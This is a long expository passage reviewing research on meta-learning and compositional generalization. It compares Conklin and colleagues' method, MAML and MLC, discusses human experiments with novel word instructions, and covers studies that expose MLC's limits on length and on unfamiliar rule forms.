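Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, used the inner step for a different purpose. Their network does not adapt to new tasks. At test time it receives a sentence without any study examples and produces an output with fixed weights, like any other trained network. The simulated step takes place only during training, where it checks whether an update that helps with one batch of examples also helps with another. Each round has four steps:

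1. Draw a first batch at random from the training set.
2. For each example in it, draw a second example from the same training set, usually a similar one. These form the second batch.
3. Take a trial step on the first batch, θ′ = θ − α∇L₁(θ).
4. Update the original weights θ to reduce the combined loss, L₁(θ) + L₂(θ′).

Ordinary training on both batches would minimize L₁(θ) + L₂(θ), so the loss on one batch would not constrain what the model learns from the other. Suppose two networks each have a loss of 1.0 on both batches. In the first network, the trial step mainly strengthens a memorized phrase that occurs only in the first batch, so the loss on the second batch stays at 1.0. In the second network, the step improves the representation of single words that both batches share, so the loss on the second batch falls to 0.4. The ordinary loss is 2.0 for both networks, but the combined loss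 is 2.0 for the first and 1.4 for the second. Training on the combined loss therefore favours weights from which learning one sentence helps with its neighbours.

Earlier work with this loss made the two batches differ in the way the training and test sets would differ, which requires knowing something about the test set. To avoid this requirement, Conklin and colleagues chose similar examples, because these tend to contain the same words in other arrangements, so memorizing a long stretch of one sentence does little for the other. The probability of drawing an example is proportional to exp(k/η), where k is its similarity to the first example. A smaller η concentrates the draws on the closest matches.

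The paper compares three measures of similarity, and its table shows a close match under each for the COGS sentence "The girl changed a sandwich beside the table."

| Measure | What it counts | A close match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | word changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, with a minus sign | The girl rolled a drink beside the table. | −2 |
| String kernel | word sequences that both sentences contain, even with gaps | The girl rolled a drink beside the table. | 0.35 |
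| Tree kernel | connected pieces that the two logical forms share when drawn as trees | A sandwich changed. | 0.55 |

The two kernels are scaled so that a perfect match scores 1. Edit distance favours sentences of the same length, while the tree kernel also finds much shorter ones, including single words such as "change". The tree kernel cannot be used on SCAN because SCAN's action sequences have no tree structure.

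Scoring every pair of training examples this way takes a lot of computation, since COGS alone has over 580 million ordered pairs. Conklin and colleagues computed the scores once, before training, and kept only the 1,000 closest matches for each example. They drew from these matches half the time and at random from the whole training set the other half.

### Results on SCAN and COGS

Conklin and colleagues used three of Keysers and colleagues' SCAN splits with high compound divergence, and the standard generalization set for COGS. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. The row "random second batch" is for a version of the procedure that keeps the trial step but chooses the second batch without regard to similarity.

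| Training | SCAN split 1, recurrent | SCAN split 2, recurrent | SCAN split 3, recurrent | COGS, recurrent | COGS, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 31.0% | 9.6% | 34.5% | 58.6% |
| Random second batch | 44.8% | 31.9% | 10.0% | 36.4% | 64.4% |
| Edit distance | 47.6% | 35.2% | 11.4% | 36.4% | 64.9% |
| String kernel | 42.2% | 33.6% | 11.4% | 36.8% | 64.8% |
| Tree kernel | – | – | – | 41.0% | 66.7% |

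The trial step helps, but similarity explains only part of the gain. On the first SCAN split, a random second batch brings 17.4 of the 20.2 points gained with edit distance. For the transformer on COGS, it brings 5.8 of the 8.1 points gained with the tree kernel. Conklin and colleagues take this as a sign that the method generally guards well against overfitting. The recurrent network on COGS gives the clearest evidence for choosing similar examples, since only the tree kernel produced a statistically significant improvement. Conklin and colleagues attribute the tree kernel's advantage to the mixed lengths of the sentences it selects, because an update that must also work for single words cannot rely on long memorized stretches.

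The absolute scores remain low. The transformer did not exceed 7% on any of the three SCAN splits. The recurrent network with edit distance outperformed T5-11B, a pretrained language model with 11 billion weights, on the first two splits but scored lower on the third (11.4% versus 16.8%). Adding GECA's fragment-swapped examples raised the recurrent network's score on the first split to 51.5%, and combining GECA with edit distance raised it to 58.9%.

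The comparison also slightly favours meta-learning, because Conklin and colleagues chose the trial step's size and η using a small sample from the COGS generalization set, but took most of the underlying networks' settings from earlier work without tuning them. They retrained everything from new random starting points before the final test, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Scores depend heavily on the starting point, and ranged from 54% to 73% in one of their COGS setups.

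Ordinary changes to the setup can matter more than the trial step. Before any meta-learning, Conklin and colleagues' transformer scored far above the 35% that Kim and Linzen's scored on COGS. The ordinary transformer in the 2022 work on copied words scored 76.14%, well above the best result in the table.

### MAML and MLC compared

All three methods train on many small tasks, but they leave the user with different kinds of network.

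| | MAML | Conklin and colleagues' method | MLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes for a new task | the weights, in a few gradient steps | nothing | the study examples in the input |
| New symbols | possible, with new vectors learned from the task's examples | only through further training | only new meanings for symbols on a fixed list |
| Extra cost in training | gradient steps inside every episode, often with second derivatives | one trial step per update, plus the similarity scores | long inputs |
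| Cost of a new task | a short training run | the method does not adapt | one pass through the network |

Goodale and Mascarenhas consider MLC much more limited than MAML, mainly because of the second row. A user can extend the vocabulary of a MAML-trained network by adding a vector for each new word, which gradient descent then trains along with the rest. The main argument for MLC is that it takes less computation. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, ran out of graphics memory with full MAML and had to use the first-order version with very small batches. Their experiments took about 5,000 hours of GPU time, although the networks were small and the languages were simple. MLC trains like an ordinary transformer, though on long inputs.

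Neither MLC nor MAML accumulates skills from one new task to the next. An MLC network can no longer apply a grammar once the study examples are removed from its input, and MAML begins every task from the same weights.

### Formal languages before English

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) used MAML to make a network learn language from fewer examples. It began with a Bayesian learner built by Yang and Piantadosi, which assigns each possible grammar a probability before seeing any data. This prior favours grammars with short descriptions. Given only "a", "aa" and "aaa", the learner infers that any number of a's is allowed, since that rule is shorter than a list of the strings. But it has to search through possible grammars, which can take days for a simple language and is not feasible for English.

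McCoy and Griffiths hoped to transfer this preference for simplicity to a network. They wrote a program that generates formal languages, sets of strings defined by a rule, and made it generate simple rules more often than complex ones. One language contains every string made of an A, then one or more C's, then an F or a B. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory, to predict the next symbol. In each of 25,000 episodes, a copy of the network trained on strings from one language, and its errors on other strings from that language determined how to change the weights it had started from.

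They then trained the network on 56 test languages. It needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner, whereas the same network with random starting weights needed roughly ten times as many. In the paper's preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that training on all 25,000 languages as one large dataset, without the inner loop, worked substantially worse.

For English, they replaced the network's first and last layers because its vocabulary had to grow from 10 symbols to 17,096 words. They trained it on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children. Its perplexity on new text was 19.66, against 19.75 for the network without meta-training. This is a tiny gain, since perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The effect was clearer on sentences with deeply nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen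 is blue." The meta-trained network was better at telling such sentences from ungrammatical ones in most of the twelve tests, especially at greater depth. *COGS* tests a related kind of productivity, but it requires the model to produce a full logical form, which is much harder than preferring one sentence to another.

*Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a published comment on this work, argues that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English. The small difference in perplexity on the full dataset supports this objection, although McCoy and Griffiths found larger gains for some combinations of network size and smaller amounts of text.

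### A preference for simplicity or a counter?

Goodale and colleagues asked whether the network had acquired a preference for simplicity. They generated 5,000 formal languages and sampled the simple ones more often in some training runs and the complex ones more often in others. If the network learns its preferences from its training languages, sampling complex languages more often should make it worse at learning simple rules from little data. They found no real difference between the two kinds of runs.

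They then meta-trained networks on just one language, changing which symbols stood for what in every episode. When the language consisted of strings such as "abc", "aabbcc" and "aaabbbccc", this helped at least as much as training on all 5,000 languages. To continue such strings correctly, a network has to count the a's. Meta-training on a single language that needs no counting, such as strings of any number of a's, gave no consistent benefit. Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training builds useful mechanisms, such as counters, which later training can find and reuse.

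Goodale and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with GRUs, simpler gated networks that cannot count the way LSTMs can. Meta-training did not help the GRUs. This fits the explanation well, but the evidence is indirect because they did not look for counters inside the LSTMs. Their complex languages were also only moderately complex, because the set had an upper limit on complexity.

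In their published paper, McCoy and Griffiths tested their own view by removing recursion, the operation that repeats or nests a pattern, from the languages used in meta-training. The network then needed more examples to learn new languages that require recursion. This shows that the content of the training languages matters, but it doesn't decide between the two explanations, because a network that is never trained on nested strings such as "aabb" is also under less pressure to develop a counter.

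*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic objection. A prior influences a Bayesian learner for as long as it learns, whereas MAML only sets the starting weights. The network then minimizes the ordinary prediction loss, which does not favour simple rules. One possible reply is that a short training run could act like a prior by keeping the weights near their starting point. Well and colleagues note that a mathematical result of this kind covers linear regression under particular assumptions. McCoy and Griffiths had trained their network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through small datasets. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, its loss on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with many possible strings.

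Well and colleagues also questioned the original measure of success, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings of a language. Those strings are short, and many of them occur in training. They tested one of McCoy and Griffiths's published networks on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 a's, the network scored perfectly on the original measure and predicted the end of the string correctly for up to 38 a's. It ended all longer strings too early. With 100,000 examples, the limit rose only to 45 a's, whereas the grammar found by the Bayesian learner works at any length.

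## How people combine newly learned words, and the network fitted to them

Everyday examples of systematic generalization make people look a little more systematic than they are, since someone who has just learned a verb and understands it with "twice" also relies on years of English. The coloured-circle language that MLC learns removes most of this help. Lake and Baroni used it to measure how systematic people are and how closely the network resembles them.

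### Seven new words in four stages

*Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) first reported the experiment, and Lake and Baroni later used the same data to test MLC. Lake and colleagues recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants learned the language of the worked example, in which "fep" triples a colour, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it.

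The 14 study examples came in four stages. Three stages, in random order, each taught one function through two examples, shown together with the four colour words. The last stage showed all 14 examples. Participants first practised by rebuilding the hidden answer to a study example from coloured circles, with corrections, for up to three rounds. They then answered new queries without feedback. The study examples stayed on the screen throughout, so wrong answers were unlikely to come from forgetting. The palette had six colours but the language used only four, so it was harder to work out a word's meaning by elimination. Every participant received a different random pairing of words with colours and functions.

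People gave the exact answer the rules prescribe 80.7% of the time. Random guessing would get a two-colour answer right 2.8% of the time, even if the length were known. People's accuracy was 88.0% on the query with "fep" alone, 83.3% on those with "blicket", 86.4% on those with "kiki" and 76.0% on the five that combined functions. Two of those five had answers six colours long, while no study example had an answer longer than four, and people got them right 72.5% of the time. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples got at most 2.5% of the queries right.

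For these figures, Lake and Baroni dropped five people who missed at least two of the questions whose answers were visible on the screen. They also dropped a person's queries for any stage in which that person had failed the practice rounds, so the last stage includes only 20 people. With no exclusions, Lake and colleagues put overall accuracy at 72.0%. The exclusions make sense for measuring what attentive people can do, but they mean that the 80.7% figure covers only people who had already shown they could reproduce the examples.

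Many of the mistakes followed one of two patterns. In 24.4% of all wrong answers, people translated each word into exactly one circle, as if the function words were colours too. For "wif blicket dax", this gives GREEN, then an arbitrary colour, then RED, when the correct answer is GREEN RED GREEN. In 23.3% of the wrong answers to queries with "kiki", people joined the two parts without swapping them, so "dax kiki lug" became RED BLUE. These percentages come from small counts. The reported accuracies and numbers of participants imply that ten of about 41 wrong answers were word-for-word translations, and that seven of the 30 wrong answers to "kiki" queries were unswapped. More than half of all the mistakes therefore fit neither pattern.

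### Guessing without examples

To test whether these mistakes came from people's prior assumptions, Lake and Baroni gave 29 other people seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", made from five unknown words, with no examples. Participants guessed what each instruction might mean and could revise their answers on a single page until they were satisfied.

Most of the 29 people followed each of three biases. Eighteen (62.1%) used exactly one circle per word, which Lake and Baroni call the one-to-one bias. Twenty-three (79.3%) put the colours in the same order as the words, which is called iconic concatenation. Twenty-seven (93.1%) gave a different answer to every instruction, in line with mutual exclusivity. Seventeen of the 29 followed all three biases. A person who did so and took "fep" to mean RED and "wif" to mean BLUE would answer RED RED for "fep fep" and RED BLUE for "fep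 wif".

A further experiment, with 22 people after exclusions, showed that the biases can weaken. Each trial had new words, a few examples and one query. When "dax" meant RED and the palette offered only RED and BLUE, 20 of the 22 gave "zup" a meaning other than RED. People followed this bias, mutual exclusivity, less consistently when the examples contradicted it or the palette had six colours. Over all six trials of this kind, 68.2% of answers followed it. Lake and colleagues suspect that people were reasoning about the experimenter's intent, since with five unnamed colours to choose from, elimination narrows the answer too little to be the likely point of the question. The preference for keeping word order was more consistent, appearing in 93.9% of answers.

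In three trials, two biases conflicted. Every colour in the palette already had a word, so a new word had to either share a colour with an existing word or stand for several circles. People split evenly between the two options.

The biases also help people learn. Expecting each word to make its own constant contribution lets people start interpreting new instructions at once, which they would have no basis for doing if they treated each instruction as an indivisible whole. Lake and colleagues point out that the biases correctly describe most of the word meanings in the instruction task. However, they mislead people about function words, where many of the errors occurred.

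### Who learns systematically

People also do well at combining things other than words. In an experiment in *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024), people learned single visual functions and then applied them in sequence. Their accuracy was high whichever order the functions came in, although linguistic theories had predicted that some orders would be harder.

Other skills vary much more from person to person. Nam and McClelland (2024), in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, taught a Sudoku technique to 271 people who had never played. Each puzzle marked one cell in a row or column, and participants had to find the digit that could go in that cell and in no other cell of the line. Two digits appeared often enough to look plausible, but only one was right. Participants worked through one explained example,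 practised on 25 similar puzzles with explanations of their errors, and then solved 64 puzzles that varied in ways they had not practised.

Only 88 of the 271 participants learned the technique by the end of practice. Most of the others chose between the two plausible digits and were right about half the time. More than half of those who succeeded were using a correct strategy by the third puzzle. They also generalized well. New digits had no detectable effect on them, and a change from rows to columns slowed them by about a quarter at first but reduced their accuracy only slightly.

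People with more schooling were more likely to succeed. None of the 40 people who had taken neither algebra nor geometry in high school learned the technique; at the overall success rate, about 13 would have. Years of education alone explained 3.2% of the variation in scores, and adding the two courses raised this to 16.8%. This is a correlation in self-reported data, and people who find abstract reasoning easy may also be more likely to take those courses. Nam and McClelland suspect that reasoning ability and schooling strengthen each other.

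In *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, a 2021 preprint of this work, Nam and McClelland also trained a neural network designed for Sudoku on the same narrow range of puzzles. It generalized perfectly to the variations its designers had built in and not at all to one they had left out. People did only slightly worse on unfamiliar variations, and the difference faded with practice. Nam and McClelland propose that people gradually learn how to learn from instructions and explanations, and they suggest meta-learning over many tasks as one way to give networks a similar ability.

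The Sudoku technique requires keeping track of several relations at once, so its low success rate doesn't contradict the 80.7% on coloured circles. But the difference means that "human-level" systematic generalization depends on the task and on which people are counted.

### Fitting MLC to people's answers

The imitated human mistakes make up a fifth of MLC's training targets, and the other 80% are correct answers, a share that Lake and Baroni chose to match human accuracy. A program produced each mistake, and a coin flip decided which kind:

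- a word-for-word translation, with one circle for every word and an arbitrary colour for any word whose colour the examples did not show;
- an answer from the episode's own grammar, except that each function with two arguments had a 50% chance of swapping them.

Applied to "dax kiki lug", such a swap gives RED BLUE, the same mistake that people made.

For the open task, Lake and Baroni trained the same kind of transformer directly on people's answers. In each episode, the network received up to five of one participant's answers as study examples and had to produce the rest. Words and colours changed at random between episodes. To test the network, they trained it on 23 or 24 participants and had it predict the others' answers, rotating until every participant had been left out once. They also trained a joint version on both tasks.

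The best run got its perfect score on the instruction task by always choosing the most probable answer. People don't always give the same answer, so Lake and Baroni also sampled answers in proportion to the network's probabilities. The table compares these samples with people's responses.

| | People | MLC, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction task: correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer is longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
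| Share of errors that translate word for word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that keep the word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |
| Open task: all three biases at once | 58.6% | 65.0% |
| One circle per word | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Colours in the order of the words | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| A different answer for every instruction | 93.1% | 99.0% |

### Comparing models by likelihood

Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a network works the way people do. The network in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) had already beaten the human average of 82.8% on part of the same task. Lake and Baroni therefore measured how probable each model made the answers people gave, right or wrong. They summed the logarithms of these probabilities. The total is negative, and a total closer to zero means a better prediction.

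A model that considers an answer impossible would get a total of minus infinity as soon as one person gave that answer. To prevent this, every model includes a lapse rate λ, the chance that a person picks a symbol at random:

P(s) = (1 − λ) · P_model(s) + λ/7

The seven symbols are the six colours and the signal that ends the answer. If a model gives GREEN a probability of 1 and λ is 0.1, the adjusted probability is 0.914 for GREEN and 0.014 for each other symbol. Lake and Baroni fitted λ separately for each model.

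| Model | Instruction task | Open task |
|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| Ordinary transformer trained on the 14 examples | −1,264.7 | – |
| Correct rules plus random lapses | −538.8 | – |
| Symbolic model with the human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC trained only to copy study examples | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| MLC trained only on correct answers | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
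| MLC | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC, joint version | −349.2 | −635.7 |

On the instruction task, Lake and Baroni count one model as better than another only if the gap is at least 8 points. The points are natural logarithms of probability, so a gap of 8 means that people's answers, taken together, are about 3,000 times as probable under the better model. Because there are some 217 answers, each one is only about 4% more probable on average. The joint version of MLC leads the symbolic model with biases by exactly 8 points, and the main version is level with the symbolic model.

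The instruction-task scores also come from a single run of each network, the one that best followed the rules. Lake and Baroni found that, across all runs, the joint version's advantage over the main version could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

The gap is much larger on the open task, where MLC beats the symbolic model by 315 points over about 200 answers. This makes a typical answer almost five times as probable under MLC. The symbolic model turns each word into one circle, so if a person repeatedly uses two circles for "fep", it must treat each use as a separate lapse. MLC succeeded in predicting people it had not trained on, but it had learned from more than twenty others who answered the same seven instructions, some of whom made similar choices. The symbolic model had only the three biases and an adjustable lapse rate. A symbolic model with more kinds of guess, fitted to the same people,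 might close part of the gap.

Some participants gave answers that no version of MLC could account for. One participant seems to have assigned a colour to each letter, which the network cannot do because it reads each word as a single symbol.

### What the likeness shows

Most of MLC's resemblance to people on the instruction task comes from the biased fifth of its training targets. Without them, its score falls from −358.1 to −496.9. Adding the same biases to the symbolic model improves its score by a similar amount, from −538.8 to −357.2. Both gains come from a description of human errors that Lake and Baroni wrote after seeing those errors. They say it is natural for the two models to perform alike. Goodale and Mascarenhas are more critical, and find MLC's match with people unsurprising because the network trained on the same task and class of grammars, then on human behaviour from that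 task.

Word-for-word translations account for 56.3% of the network's errors but only 24.4% of people's. The training recipe made half of the biased targets word-for-word translations, and the other half were often correct because no swap happened. Translations therefore made up more than half of the wrong targets, and the network's errors resemble those targets more than they resemble people's errors.

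A smaller part of MLC's similarity to people was not built in. When trained only on correct answers, MLC still predicts people's responses 42 points better than a model that applies the correct rules with random lapses, so its uncertainty must fall partly where people make mistakes. The main version also predicts which of the ten queries people find harder (a correlation of 0.79), but this is weaker evidence because long answers give any learner more chances to make a mistake.

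The experiment on when people depart from these biases is a better test, because the joint network had not trained on it. The network gave new words new meanings in 98.0% of its samples, regardless of the counterexamples and the size of the palette, while people did so in 68.2% of their answers. It kept the word order in 66.7% of cases, against 93.9% for people. Lake and Baroni call the comparison extremely unfavourable to the network, which could use the palette only to rule out missing colours. They then trained a new network on these participants' answers and told it which colours were available, and it gave new words new meanings 68.6% of the time and kept the word order 93.8% of the time. The method can reproduce a human pattern after training on data that show it, but here it did not predict the pattern in advance.

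People and networks can also score well on the same task while solving it in different ways. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, had people and meta-trained recurrent networks uncover the red tiles on a grid while avoiding the blue ones. Some boards followed a simple rule, such as symmetry. Others came from a program that matched the statistics of those boards without using the rule. People did better on the rule-based boards, while the networks did slightly better on the statistically matched ones. These networks learned by reinforcement and differ from MLC's transformer, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that a network can learn from rule-based tasks without relying on the rule as people do.

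Goodale and Mascarenhas have a more basic objection, which depends on the difference between competence, what a mind is able to do, and performance, what a person does on a given occasion. Someone who had an unpleasant experience with a man called Bill might stumble over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and still have a fully systematic command of English. A network that matches people's mistakes therefore tells us about their performance, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was about the system that produces the behaviour. Lake and Baroni would have to reply with the network trained only on correct answers, and Goodale and Mascarenhas report that this network fails on queries that nobody has yet given to people.

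### Adult skill and how children get it

The participants also had no equivalent of MLC's 100,000 training episodes; they learned the language in about 23 minutes. Lake and Baroni answer that MLC models the skill adults already have, not how they acquired it, so the episodes stand in for whatever happened to a person before the experiment. This answer is consistent, but it means that a close match to adults is no evidence that adults became systematic through practice.

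Lake and Baroni concede that no child trains on thousands of artificial grammars, but argue that incentive and practice could improve children's compositional skills. Children's ability to compose functions seems to change between infancy and preschool, they get better at learning words as they grow, and they need years of schooling to learn mathematics and programming.

Young children can combine new functions. Piantadosi and Aslin (2016), in *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood*, found that children aged three and a half to four and a half could predict the result of applying two new functions together at better than chance, without training or feedback on the combination. In *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings*, kindergarteners and first graders continued curves that combined two patterns, such as a wave whose swings keep growing, and nearly half included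 the combination in their drawings without having been taught how. An earlier task, which required remembering several transformations of a picture, had been too hard for children under seven and a half.

The age at which children succeed depends heavily on the task, and they have some of the ability before formal schooling. Practice in the first years of life may contribute to it, but the ability could also improve with age simply by maturing. Nam and McClelland suggest that built-in learning systems may support skills that nearly everyone acquires, such as understanding language, while explicit reasoning about several relations at once depends at least partly on education. This division fits the results for both the children and the Sudoku players.

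## Where episode-trained networks fail

The results of training a network on episodes depend heavily on the design of the episodes. Meta-learning usually starts from a collection of related tasks and looks for what they share. On SCAN, researchers already know that the network should learn to recombine parts, and they have to invent tasks that teach it to. In *Challenges of Acquiring Compositional Inductive Biases via Meta-Learning*, Mitchell, Finn and Manning (2021) varied both the family of practice tasks and the procedure for picking study examples on SCAN. Performance was highly sensitive to both, and they called the existing methods "brittle and difficult to interpret".

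Other researchers had raised parts of this problem earlier. In comments published by the conference NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer of Lake's 2019 paper found the method's success unsurprising, since shuffled episodes force the network to treat "jump" and "walk" as pointers into its memory. The reviewer objected that a designer must already know which parts of the input correspond to which parts of the output, which is easy to see in SCAN but much harder in realistic data. It was also unclear where the study examples for a real query would come from. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) argued that a meta-learner has learning biases of its own. Even when every practice task follows a rule, it may learn the statistical patterns the rule produces instead of the rule itself.

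Lake and Baroni later released their trained MLC networks, so other researchers could test them. Most of these tests change a grammar or a query slightly and record whether accuracy drops. Willkomm and colleagues tested the released networks and trained their own copy, which answers 95.2% of new queries correctly on the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni used for checking. The released networks score between 95.2% and 96.4%. Figures from Willkomm and colleagues below are for their copy unless otherwise noted. They trained each network only once, so small differences between networks mean little.

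### Repeating a word once or nine times

Goodale and Mascarenhas changed one rule of the coloured-circle language, the rule for "fep", which originally repeats a colour three times. They replaced three with other numbers, changed the study examples to match, and gave the new episodes to the released network that had trained only on correct answers. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, but not nine times or only once. Every function rule in MLC's training data produces two to eight colours when its arguments are single words.

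The failure at one repetition is more revealing because the rule is very easy and puts no strain on memory. If "fep" repeats a colour once, "dax fep" means RED. Willkomm and colleagues tested this rule and found that the transformers gave the colour twice in 95–99% of the simplest queries, as every rule of this form in their training would require.

Goodale and Mascarenhas found that when the rule lay outside the range of two to eight, the network failed even on queries that appeared with their answers among the study examples, where it only had to copy. MLC trains on copying in every episode, so the network had more training on this skill than on any other.

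Accuracy also fell gradually between two and eight repetitions. Goodale and Mascarenhas connect this with the rarity of rules with long outputs in the training data, but rarity alone is probably not the cause. On queries that apply one function to single words, Willkomm and colleagues found accuracies of 94–99% for rules of every length from two to eight, although the share of training examples that use such rules falls from 74% to 0.2% over that range. Goodale and Mascarenhas had kept Lake and Baroni's original queries, several of which combine functions. With six repetitions, the answer to "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" is nine colours long, longer than any answer in training. Some of the decline may therefore come from the length of the whole answer.

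They also trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. One mixture left out every rule with an output of four colours. The network trained on it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training included rules with outputs of three and five colours. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to fill this gap easily, which seems likely, but nobody has tested this.

Another mixture made all lengths from two to eight equally common, and the network trained on it struggled to generalize at all. The limit of eight colours per answer may explain this. An eight-colour rule can only take single words as arguments, because longer arguments would push the answer past the limit. A training set with many long rules therefore contains fewer cases in which one function applies to the result of another, which the test queries often require.

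### The longest practised answer

When Willkomm and colleagues gave the network the correct first eight colours of a longer answer, the probability that it would end its answer there was at least 0.98. They also added longer examples to the study examples, and the network reproduced none of those with more than eight colours.

The network can copy a long study example from its input, but it usually fails on new queries of the same length. It reproduced at least 85% of study examples that had nine or ten words and short answers. On new nine-word queries it was correct only 16.3% of the time, even though the answers were no longer than eight colours, and on queries of ten or more words it scored below 1%.

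These results agree with Lake and Baroni's condition that test episodes must resemble the practised ones, and with their network's failure on SCAN's length split. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, also consider length a poor test of whether a network has learned to learn. They argue that any current transformer will fail on a long enough problem, so inconsistent answers to problems of ordinary size should count for more. This is reasonable, but the cut-off is odd even for a limit on capacity. A learner that ran out of memory would get gradually worse and would cope better with simple answers than with complicated ones, whereas the network stops at eight colours whatever they are.

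### Rules of an unfamiliar form

MLC's training data is narrow in other ways besides length. The meta-grammar always puts the function word after its first argument. A function takes one or two arguments and uses each at least once, and every primitive stands for exactly one colour. Willkomm and colleagues broke these conventions one at a time. In each of 500 episodes, they replaced one function with an unusual one and showed it in the study examples as often as an ordinary function. The table gives the results for single-word arguments, with "fep" as the function word.

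| Rule | Example | Study examples reproduced | New queries correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised form, one argument | dax fep | 100% | 94% |
| Practised form, two arguments | dax fep wif | 100% | 95% |
| Function word first, one argument | fep dax | 91% | 45% |
| Function word first, two arguments | fep dax wif | 69% | 13% |
| Function word last, two arguments | dax wif fep | 68% | 15% |
| Three arguments | dax fep wif lug | 100% | 34% |
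| Second argument dropped, first one doubled | dax fep wif → RED RED | 100% | 31% |
| Single argument returned once | dax fep → RED | 38% | 6% |
| Only the first of two arguments returned | dax fep wif → RED | 24% | 1% |

Some of these rows are weak evidence about generalization because the network cannot reproduce the examples it was shown. The rules with three arguments or a dropped argument are more informative, because the network copies every study example correctly but applies the rule correctly to other words only about a third of the time.

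The network's mistakes are regular. When the function word comes first, it mostly answers with one colour per word, as if "fep" were a colour too. The network trained only on correct answers makes this mistake at least as often, so the cause cannot be the imitated human errors that Lake and Baroni included in the training targets, even though those include similar word-for-word translations. When a rule drops an argument, most of the networks keep it and return both colours. The exception is again the network trained only on correct answers, which scored 66% on the rule that doubles the first argument.

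A control shows that novelty alone does not cause the failures. Two arguments can fill seven positions in 126 ways if each appears at least once. All 126 arrangements occur somewhere in the training grammars, but 19 never occur with functions that take a single word on each side. Willkomm and colleagues tested the network on such functions with those 19 arrangements, and it got 95.3% of the queries right, compared with 95.6% for 19 arrangements it had practised with such functions. The control is less demanding than it sounds, because seven-position rules almost always take single words anyway. The study examples therefore look just like those of a practised rule, and only the hidden grammar is new.

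The network is equally rigid about the meanings of words. Willkomm and colleagues gave a word such as "dax" the meaning BLUE YELLOW, left out the example that shows it alone, and kept examples in which it appears with other words. If "wif" is GREEN, "wif dax" is GREEN BLUE YELLOW. The network always worked out the meaning of such a word when it stood for one colour, but never when it stood for two, and answered with a single colour instead. Even in the 328 of 1,000 episodes where it reproduced all 14 study examples correctly, including those with "dax", it gave one colour for "dax" alone. Showing the word alone with both its colours did not help either.

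Lake and Baroni's stated limits cover most of these failures, since the networks had never practised such rules. Willkomm and colleagues accept this for the rule forms alone, but argue that the contrast with the control shows something more. The network handles new pairings of familiar components just as well as old ones, yet fails when a single property changes, even though the examples are just as frequent. The contrast helps describe what the network can do, but a defender of MLC could reply that only the changed rules fell outside the practised range.

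### How new the test grammars are

The 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni used for checking closely resemble the training grammars. Woydt and colleagues measured this overlap before Willkomm and colleagues did, comparing only each grammar's set of three function rules and ignoring the words and colours. Of the 200 sets, 179 also occur among the 100,000 training grammars.

Willkomm and colleagues, a group that shares several members with the first, refined the comparison and counted 178 repeated grammars, one fewer. They treated two function rules as the same only if the rules had the same number and kind of arguments around the function word and the output used those arguments in the same order. The order of the rules also matters, because the first rule that fits a string always applies. If the rules must also be in the same order, 147 of the 200 grammars repeat a training grammar.

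In addition, 84% of the training grammars have the same three rules as at least one other. This does not make Lake and Baroni's results wrong, because their main claim rests on a comparison with people on the same episodes, and the network always has to infer new word meanings from the study examples.

The network's average score on these grammars is 95.2%, but its accuracy varies widely between kinds of query. It answers more than 99% of queries correctly when they contain no function or when the last function applied takes just one word. When the last function takes a string on each side, as "kiki" does, the network gets 74.0% right. The four easiest kinds of query make up 74.2% of the set.

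### Longer queries and wider arguments

Accuracy falls well before the network reaches the limits of its training. Willkomm and colleagues found that accuracy dropped from 98.4% to 64.5% as queries grew from two words to eight, with answers of no more than eight colours. The accuracy of Lake's recurrent network with a memory, retrained on the same episodes, fell from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both networks still copied at least 99% of the study examples.

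Accuracy still falls on longer queries when each grammar and its study examples are held fixed, so the drop is not only because long queries come with harder grammars. On 293 grammars that offered suitable queries of every length, accuracy fell from 92.7% at three words to 67.1% at eight. The training data is a likely reason, since 69% of the training queries have two to four words and only 8% have six or more.

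The network also makes errors on queries that contain no functions. In one test, the queries were strings of only colour words, so the correct answer was one colour per word in the same order. Most people assume this reading before they have seen any examples. With eight words, the network got 98.8% of the strings right if they repeated a single word but only 64.0% if they mixed several.

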